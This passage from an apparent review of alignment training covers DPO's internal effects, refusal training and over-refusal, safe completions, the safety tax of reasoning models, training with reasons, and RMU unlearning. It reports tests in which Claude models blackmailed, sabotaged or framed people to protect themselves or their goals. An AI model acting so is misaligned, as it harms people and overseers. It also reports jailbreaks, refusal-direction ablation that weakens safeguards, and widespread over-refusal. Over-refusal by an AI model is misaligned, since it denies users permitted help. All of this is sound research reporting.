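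The two responses in a preference pair should differ in the behavior that training is meant to change. If a model already behaves well on a prompt, training it to prefer one good response over another may do more harm than leaving the prompt out.

### What DPO changes inside a model

Even when DPO works, the cause of the old behavior can survive. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* by using DPO to train GPT-2 Medium on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while its perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

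They then looked at the model's neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the current activation, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the activation. Some of these vectors promote insults and swear words. DPO barely changed these vectors or any of the model's other weights. Every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original.

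Training changed how strongly the toxic vectors contributed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activation out of the regions where the toxic neurons switch on. Much of this shift came from neurons that were inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in this model typically outputs a small negative number instead of zero, so when training moves its vector one way, the neuron pushes the activation slightly the other way. Thousands of these pushes can have a large combined effect even though each part of the model changes only slightly.

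Lee and colleagues confirmed that the toxic vectors still worked. A small internal change that made the toxic neurons easier to activate brought toxicity back to 0.458 without raising perplexity.

They also tried steering the original model by subtracting a toxicity direction from the last layer's activations. Toxicity fell to 0.245 at a similar perplexity, so one subtraction achieved most of the reduction that training did. Like the training, it left the toxic vectors in the weights.

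Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the toxic vectors survive but dispute how the model avoids using them. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average output after DPO and changed nothing else. If weaker activation of toxic neurons explained the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it. They then did the same with every neuron that DPO had shifted away from toxicity. The last two columns of the table give the fall in toxicity as a percentage of the fall from DPO.

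| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | From 256 toxic neurons | From all neurons that shifted away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

The toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest comes from very small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Neurons whose vectors point toward toxicity contribute less, and neurons whose vectors point the opposite way contribute more. Only 52% to 58% of all neurons shifted away from toxicity, and the others shifted toward it. The final improvement is the difference between these two large effects, so copying only the helpful shifts could reduce toxicity more than DPO did.

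Averaging may understate the role of a toxic neuron that fires strongly on only a few tokens, but the gap between 3% and 85% in Llama is probably too large for this to explain fully. GPT-2, the only model that Lee and colleagues studied, is also the one where the toxic neurons matter most.

Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without any training. They changed the output of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. Toxicity matched the level after DPO in Llama and was lower than after DPO in the other three models. However, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real ones less well than before. Llama's word-overlap score fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

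These findings make it unlikely that a developer could truly remove the behavior after DPO by deleting a few bad neurons. They also suggest that the protection is fragile, because it depends on many small adjustments that later changes to the model could disturb. Both studies are about toxicity in fairly small models, and neither shows that DPO suppresses sycophancy or cheating in the same way.

### When negative examples help

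Despite their dangers, negative examples can be useful in training, as results from mathematics show. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers are correct. One version learned only from its wrong answers. It improved on the original model at every number of attempts they tested, up to 256 per problem, and often matched or beat standard methods that use both right and wrong answers.

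Training only on correct answers raised the success rate for a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. The model's answers had become less varied, and it presumably settled on one approach to each problem even when that approach failed.

The squeezing effect helps to explain why learning from mistakes worked so well. The model had just generated the wrong answers itself, so they were generally answers it was likely to give, as in the example that started at 0.6. Suppressing them shifts probability to the model's next most likely answers, which are often correct if the model is good at mathematics. By the same reasoning, suppressing flattery should work if the model's next most likely reply is frank. A developer can check this beforehand by sampling several replies to each prompt and reading the ones that don't flatter.

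Penalizing answers that are already unlikely is much less useful. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces the squeezing effect in DPO to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already distinguishes from good ones. *SPS* (2026) argues that squeezing also reduces variety during reinforcement learning, as probability accumulates on tokens that already dominate. Negative examples can still preserve variety in other cases, because the effect can depend on how likely the suppressed reply was. In the two toy examples, suppressing a reply with probability 0.6 evened out the distribution, while suppressing one with probability 0.01 made it more lopsided.

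Wrong answers can also be too close to right ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns considerably more from near misses than from random wrong answers. But a near miss contains many correct steps, and penalizing the whole answer penalizes those steps too. Ren illustrates this with a question about how many odd primes are smaller than 30. One answer lists the primes correctly but leaves out 29 when picking the odd ones, so it gives eight instead of nine. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, penalizes every token of that answer.

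Ren measured how penalizing wrong answers affects the probability of correct ones on 40 mathematics questions with eight answers each. On most questions, one large training step raised the probability of the correct answers much more when the training ignored the wrong answers than when it penalized them. A remedy is to weaken the penalty on tokens in wrong answers that resemble those in correct ones, which improved average performance on mathematics benchmarks.

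The role of negative examples can also change during training. In their study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues measured whether each part of the loss, at different points in training, was moving the model toward or away from the answers it gave once fully trained. With NPO, the negative examples moved the model toward its final answers throughout. With DPO, on prompts from a different dataset than the training pairs, the preferred answers moved the model toward its final answers early in training and the rejected answers moved it away, but these effects later reversed.

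The model won fewer comparisons when the researchers removed either the rejected answers early in training or the preferred answers late, so pulling against the final answers was not a sign of harm. They conclude that the preferred and rejected answers restrain each other, and warn against explaining a whole DPO run by the effect of a single negative step. That is a fair objection to the simplest version of the squeezing argument, but it doesn't undermine the direct measurements of displacement, which cover entire runs.

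### Keeping the preferred answer likely

Changing the loss can also limit displacement. To see how displacement arises under DPO, suppose the gradient of the preferred answer's log probability has a squared length of 4, the rejected answer's has a squared length of 9, and their dot product is 5 because the answers are similar. According to the analysis by Jian and colleagues, a small DPO step changes the preferred answer's log probability in proportion to 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected answer's in proportion to 5 − 9 = −4. The preferred answer's log probability falls whenever the dot product exceeds the squared length of its gradient. CHES has the same form but uses summed activations instead of gradients.

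*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 1. The table compares a factor of 0.75 with an added supervised loss at half the strength of DPO's push.

| Loss | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | 2 |
| DPO with supervised loss | +1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

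Both changes make the preferred answer more likely but suppress the rejected answer less. *DPO-Shift* proves that its method involves this trade-off when the two gradients are aligned, as they were for 71% of the UltraFeedback pairs it tested. It recommends a factor close to 1, which narrows the gap only slightly, and reports better results than DPO on a conversation test.

Changing the loss cannot help when a pair contains no useful information, and deleting such pairs is easier than designing a loss that tolerates them. The same paper quotes a pair from UltraFeedback in which the preferred and rejected answers are both "Female." In another pair, the answers differ mainly in whether they call the person who got a Coke "Dan, the protagonist" or just "Dan".

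Wang and colleagues used their findings about timing to design a version of DPO that starts with only the preferred answers and gradually shifts all the weight to the rejected ones. It won more comparisons than standard DPO on every model they tried, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Jian and colleagues instead combine supervised training and DPO in a single procedure and add a penalty when the rejected answer's gradient is larger than the preferred one's.

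Ren's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This is meant to make the rejected answers likely enough that suppressing them causes less squeezing. ChatGPT and Claude compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned only on the preferred answers before DPO.

| Epochs of DPO | Wins according to ChatGPT | Wins according to Claude |
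|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse at first, as expected, but better after DPO. The two judges' estimates of the benefit differ considerably. The method is reasonable when the rejected answers are only somewhat worse than the preferred ones, such as replies that are too long. If the rejected answers contain dangerous instructions or abuse, the method teaches the model the behavior the developer wants to suppress, and DPO might not fully undo that. For such cases, Ren suggests fine-tuning on a varied set of acceptable answers before DPO, so that the suppressed probability shifts to better answers.

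## Training refusals and other replacement answers

Training a model to give a chosen replacement answer lets a developer control where the probability removed from the unwanted answer goes. For dangerous requests, the usual replacement is a refusal. Developers can use the same approach for other behaviors, such as training a flattering model to give frank answers, but researchers have measured the side effects most thoroughly for refusals.

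Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the standard loss as

*L* = α *L*(harmful prompts, refusals) + (1 − α) *L*(harmless prompts, helpful answers)

Each term is the model's ordinary prediction error on the answers, and α sets the weight of the refusals. The dangerous answer doesn't appear in the loss, so it becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely. Nothing in the loss specifically trains the model to forget how to give the dangerous answer. The updates also shrink as the training succeeds, unlike in gradient ascent.

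Developers can also train on preference pairs in which the refusal is the preferred answer. However, Razin and colleagues found that DPO can lower the refusal rate when both answers in a pair are refusals. A third option is reinforcement learning that rewards harmless responses.

### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Researchers usually test for over-refusal with two collections of prompts. XSTest has 250 handwritten harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. OR-Bench has 80,000 machine-written ones, including a hard subset of 1,319. They count refusals by searching for phrases like "I cannot" or by having another model classify the replies.

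Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal with a measure of similarity between prompts, called a kernel. In a simplified form for a single refusal token, it is

*K*(*x*′, *x*) = ⟨∇*z*(*x*′), ∇*z*(*x*)⟩

Here ∇*z*(*x*) lists how strongly each of the model's weights affects the refusal's logit on prompt *x*. A small training step on *x* changes the refusal's logit on another prompt *x*′ in proportion to *K*(*x*′, *x*). If the same weights matter for both prompts, a refusal learned on one carries over to the other.

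Suppose a model has two weights, one that responds mainly to alarming wording and one that responds to harmful intent. Let the gradients of the refusal's logit be (3, 1) for a harmful prompt, (3, −1) for a harmless look-alike and (1, −1) for an ordinary prompt. Training the model to refuse the harmful prompt then raises that logit by 10 units on the harmful prompt, 8 on the look-alike and 2 on the ordinary prompt.

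Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models and a Llama model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models became safe on over 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of look-alikes rose above 20%. In the smallest model, even a question about how hurricanes form reached a refusal probability of about 10% partway through training. The measured similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high and stayed roughly constant, so the training evidently didn't teach the model to tell them apart. (They measured it on 25 prompts of each kind and only for the first token of the reply.)

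Xue and colleagues studied which parts of a harmful training prompt cause refusals to spread to other prompts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving them legally. They call the harmless remainder a refusal trigger. GPT-4o then wrote three versions of each trigger, each less similar to the original than the last. The table gives refusal rates for an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which had already been modified to refuse very little.

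| Prompt | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | With harmless data (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The last column supports the trigger account, because refusals become less common as the prompts become less similar. The refusals-only column is less informative, since that model refused almost everything. But the most extreme result is hard to explain by triggers. After training with Alpaca, a generic set of harmless instructions, the model refused 96% of grade-school math problems, which have almost nothing in common with the harmful prompts.

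How far refusals spread depends heavily on the training setup. Lu and colleagues also took their harmless instructions from Alpaca, and their Llama 3 model refused 41% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Xue and colleagues' model refused 99.9% of them, although it started from a different version of Llama 3.

### An audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. They published the audit in May 2026, but most of the models belong to older generations, and it includes no proprietary ones. A selection of the results:

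| Model | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Harmful prompts answered unsafely, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.6% | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

Across all the models, the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones was −0.03, so how often a model wrongly refuses barely predicts whether it is safe. Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both counts.

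The trade-off may still be real. The correlation compares models from different developers, some of whom trained their models better. When Lu and colleagues trained a single model for longer, it refused more harmful prompts and also more harmless prompts that resembled them.

The results also depend on the test. Airavata looks like the worst model in the table on OR-Bench and a fairly good one on XSTest, while Teuken does worse on XSTest. Al Hasan and Biswas also used two models as judges. The judges' estimates of over-refusal correlated at 0.99, but their estimates of unsafe compliance correlated at only 0.36, mostly because they gave different verdicts on answers that mixed warnings with some help. The figures for unsafe compliance are therefore much less certain than those for over-refusal.

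Over-refusal also affected some groups more than others. On ToxiGen, a hate speech test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. The trigger account would predict this if group names appear often in the hateful prompts that models learn to refuse.

### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

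If refusals spread through what harmful and harmless prompts share, the harmless training data should share as much as possible with the harmful data. The example with two weights shows why. If both pushes are equally strong, training the model to refuse one prompt and answer another moves the weights along the difference between the two prompts' gradients. The table gives the resulting change in the refusal's logit.

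| Training | Harmful prompt | Look-alike | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful prompts | +10 | +8 | +2 |
| Also answer ordinary prompts | +8 | +4 | 0 |
| Also answer look-alikes | +2 | −2 | −2 |

Training a model to answer ordinary prompts keeps it from refusing them, but it may still refuse look-alikes, which are harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. Training it to answer look-alikes cancels the effect of alarming wording, so that only intent affects whether it refuses. The same cancellation caused trouble when DPO preferred "No" to "Never", because the developer wanted to keep what the two answers had in common. Here, it also makes refusals of the harmful prompt increase much more slowly.

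Xue and colleagues tested this by training on answers to 248 harmless prompts made from the triggers, instead of about 22,000 generic instructions. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3 model:

| Test | Before | Generic data | Matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Math problems refused | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
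| Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched data worked far better with about a ninetieth as many examples, though it made the model modestly less safe. When the researchers built the harmless data from less similar versions of the triggers, refusals of general questions rose back to between 55% and 60%, so most of the improvement came from the similarity. Even the matched data only partly repaired the problem. The paper states that refusals fell below their original level, but they did so in just 2 of its 20 comparisons across models and training methods.

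Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) got a similar result in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the prompts that produced both harmful and safe answers. They then took the half of these prompts that had produced harmful answers most often and trained the model on its own safe answers to them. In the mixed version, every second example was a harmless prompt written in the style of a jailbreak, with a helpful answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

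| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The training made successful jailbreaks about five times rarer, but the overcorrection was severe, and the model came to refuse a third of plain harmless prompts. Training on ordinary prompts had little effect on these refusals, so the jailbreak examples, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused them. Mixing in matched harmless prompts reversed more than half of the increase in refusals on plain prompts. On jailbreak-style prompts, the model trained on random jailbreaks recovered more than the one trained on the hardest jailbreaks,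 but it was also less safe.

### Separating the prompts before training refusals

Lu and colleagues propose making harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes less similar inside the model before ordinary refusal training. Their method, contrastive refinement, uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 look-alikes from XSTest. At a middle layer, it pulls together the activations of prompts from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups, most strongly where they are hardest to tell apart, while the later layers stay frozen. Lu and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that this lowers an upper bound on the kernel.

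| Model and method | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard training | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, look-alikes added to the training data | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive refinement | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, standard training | 59% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B, look-alikes added to the training data | 59% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B, contrastive refinement | 85% | 91% |

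The method also did well on XSTest, but its training data included those prompts, so the OR-Bench results are better evidence. Simply adding the XSTest look-alikes to the training data helped Qwen somewhat but did not help Llama. This may be because the look-alikes, unlike the triggers, did not come from the harmful prompts in the training set.

With contrastive refinement, Llama's accuracy on two sets of science questions fell from 56% to 51% and from 45% to 39%. A judge model rated the refined models' answers better than those from standard training in about 46% of comparisons for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, where 50% would mean no difference.

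### Ablating a false-refusal direction

Over-refusal is itself an unwanted behavior, so a developer can try to remove it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, did this with directional ablation. They computed two directions from 128 prompts of each kind:

- True refusal, *v*: the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones
- False refusal, *w*: the average activation for look-alikes that the model refuses minus the average for harmless prompts

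The two directions overlap, so ablating *w* also removes part of *v*. To avoid this, they first subtracted the overlap:

*w*′ = *w* − λ(*v*·*w*)*v*

Here *v* has a length of 1. At λ = 1, *w*′ is at a right angle to *v*, and a smaller λ leaves some overlap and makes the model more permissive. If *v* = (1, 0) and *w* = (3, 4), for example, then *w*′ = (0, 4), and ablating it leaves the first coordinate untouched. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

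| Direction ablated | Harmful prompts answered | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal, at a right angle to true refusal | 3.1% | 65.6% |

With the extra step, the model answered more than four times as many harmless prompts and hardly any more harmful ones. Without that step, the ablation would have made it much less safe. The gains were smaller in the other four models tested. Llama-3-8B, for instance, went from answering 27.3% of the hard OR-Bench prompts to 47.6%, while its answers to harmful prompts rose from 3.1% to 6.1%. MMLU accuracy changed by less than one point in all five models.

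The method did less well when Lu and colleagues applied it to models they had trained themselves. In Qwen2.5-7B it matched contrastive refinement on OR-Bench, but a judge preferred the edited model's answers to the unedited model's only 36% of the time. In Llama-3-8B the share of OR-Bench prompts answered fell from 59% to 53%. The procedure evidently needs a model in which the two kinds of refusal are reasonably separate.

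*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, raises a more serious objection. It compares five ways of steering models away from over-refusal, including this one. The edited models mostly kept their general abilities and their refusals of plainly harmful requests, but they were more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even when the method was designed to preserve true refusals. A direction at a right angle to the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts may still help the model recognize disguised harmful prompts. Ordinary safety tests can miss this damage, so anyone who uses such an edit should also test it against jailbreaks.

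### Safe completions

These repairs all keep the refusal and try to make the model refuse the right prompts. OpenAI instead changed what the model learns to say. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training is brittle because it makes the answer depend on whether the user means harm, which a prompt often doesn't reveal. They give two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, both asking for the same information. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, fully answered the version that sounded like a technical exercise and refused the more suspicious-sounding one outright.

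Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's intent. In a first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is a score for helpfulness and *s* a score for safety, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer way of reaching their goal. Some invented scores show how this works.

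| Response to a risky request | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Helpful answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation. If the reward were the sum, the full dangerous answer would score 1.0, almost the same as the bare refusal. Even with multiplication, a response with a minor violation can score higher than a perfectly safe one, as the last row shows.

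Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with an unclear purpose and about equally safe on the rest. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, but the extra failures were probably mild, as one would expect from the reward.

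The safe-completion model's helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which scores a bare refusal lowest and a refusal with safety advice higher. The human ratings are more convincing. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

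OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the training method than the controlled pair, which showed the same shift toward milder failures.

Safe completions also help when a model mistakes a harmless question for a dangerous one, because the user still gets a general answer or a useful suggestion instead of nothing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues a similar goal by using steering to turn refusals into explanations with constructive alternatives, without changing whether the model refuses.

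### What refusals cost a reasoning model

The content of a replacement answer also affects abilities unrelated to safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful prompts with one of two kinds of refusal. The first had a short, fixed thought followed by a direct refusal. The second came from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning that another model wrote.

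| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions and one of the three tests, the model lost 69% of its accuracy above chance. SafeChain harmed reasoning much less, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful prompts.

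SafeChain improved safety little or not at all in two other models. LIMO32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning, so Huang and colleagues suggest that refusals do less damage when they resemble what the model would have written anyway.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model rewrite the training refusals in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained it on the result.

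| Refusals used in training | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, model's own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 (reasons from a written policy) | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT (structured harm assessment) | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before any refusal training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety. The rewriting recovered more than three-quarters of the reasoning score lost to training on direct refusals. It probably also made the short, fixed thoughts more varied, so familiar wording may not explain the whole gain. But R1-ACT contains actual reasoning and lowered the score nearly as much in its original wording, so short, fixed thoughts can't be the only cause.

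Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. They conclude that the training mainly activates knowledge already in the model. If so, many developers train on far more refusals than they need, and each extra one moves the model further from its normal way of writing.

Researchers disagree about how much of this loss is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss. It cites earlier work in which human-feedback training also weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and notes that the known remedies still left a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as any drop in reasoning performance after safety training, which allows for a tax of zero. Its method, reinforcement learning on prompts of moderate difficulty,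 is meant to achieve that. Rewording the same refusals reduced the loss from 39 points to 9, so the size of the tax is not fixed.

### Training with reasons

The wording of a replacement answer can also determine how widely the new behavior applies. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with misbehavior by its Claude 4 models in fictional tests. In these tests, a model working as an agent could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

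The researchers first tried the obvious fix, training the model on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. Then they generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. In a third dataset, which didn't resemble the test at all, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

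| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-test examples, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test examples with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| Near-test examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

The examples of good behavior alone had little effect, even though every one showed the assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Each example is consistent with many lessons. The assistant may have avoided blackmail because blackmail is wrong, or it may have just ignored the opportunity, which was more common in responses that gave no reasons. Anthropic makes the same point in a proposal called model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents about the intended principles and the reasons for them before training it on any demonstrations.

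The advice data worked as well as a near-test dataset 28 times its size. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. That result is more important because a model could do well on the original test by learning only about blackmail and sabotage. Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on near-test dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training against a visible behavior can also teach a model to conceal it.

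The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19% instead of 1%, although the unrevised answers presumably contained reasons too. The quality of the reasoning seems to matter at least as much as its presence.

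A model can also learn the reasons for good behavior without training on replacement answers. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Similar gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

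## Unlearning by redirecting internal representations

A model that refuses dangerous questions usually still contains the knowledge needed to answer them, and a successful jailbreak can extract it. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets that knowledge. It retrains the model so that text about a dangerous topic produces scrambled activations partway through the network. RMU counts as removal in intention because it specifies no replacement answer, although it works by redirecting activations.

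The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a test of 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that lies close to dangerous knowledge, so a model that scores poorly on them would probably be little help to an attacker. The researchers used RMU on the first two subjects. Their forget set consisted of biology papers and documents about hacking, and their retain set was Wikipedia text. The loss is

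*L* = ‖*h*(forget) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *h* is the activation at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the original model's activation on the same text. The random unit vector *u* stays fixed throughout training, *c* sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight of the retain data.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. If *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, the target is (6, 8). Two questions about viruses start with activations at (1, 2) and (2, −1), so their forget losses are 61 and 97. Training moves both activations toward (6, 8). The activation for a harmless question, at (2, 1), should stay where it is. With α = 1,200, the value the researchers chose for the chat model Zephyr-7B, moving that activation by 0.3 would add 108 to the loss, more than either virus question contributes.

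For Zephyr, the researchers computed the loss at layer 7 and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it. These are the results for three models:

| Model | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

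Zephyr lost 84% of its above-chance accuracy on biosecurity and only 3% on MMLU. Three older unlearning methods left its biosecurity accuracy above 43% and lowered its MMLU accuracy far more.

However, the MMLU average obscures large drops in accuracy on neighboring subjects. Yi-34B's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 22.3% on virology, slightly worse than guessing, and from 84% to 46% on computer security. Its accuracy on college biology fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%. In a separate test, the researchers had Zephyr unlearn law but keep jurisprudence, and its jurisprudence accuracy dropped from 71.3% to 37.0%.

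Training on Wikipedia text teaches the model little about the boundary between dangerous and ordinary virology. The researchers had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. With refusals, by contrast, harmless examples that closely matched the harmful ones worked best. A likely reason is that RMU moves the representations of a whole topic toward a single point, and retain data from the same topic counteracts this.

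RMU is still a standard baseline, but newer methods outperform it. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a projection method that left models with less hazardous knowledge and higher MMLU accuracy than RMU or NPO did.

### Why the answers turn into gibberish

If RMU worked perfectly, every token in a text about the forgotten topic would have the activation *cu* at the chosen layer. In the toy example, both virus questions end up at (6, 8), so the later layers get no information about which one the user asked. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025), the small differences that remain between activations act like noise, and the logits of possible next tokens vary randomly around values unrelated to the question. On 3,260 WMDP questions, the highest logit at each step was typically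 lower in the RMU model than in the original, which is consistent with the model being less confident about what to write.

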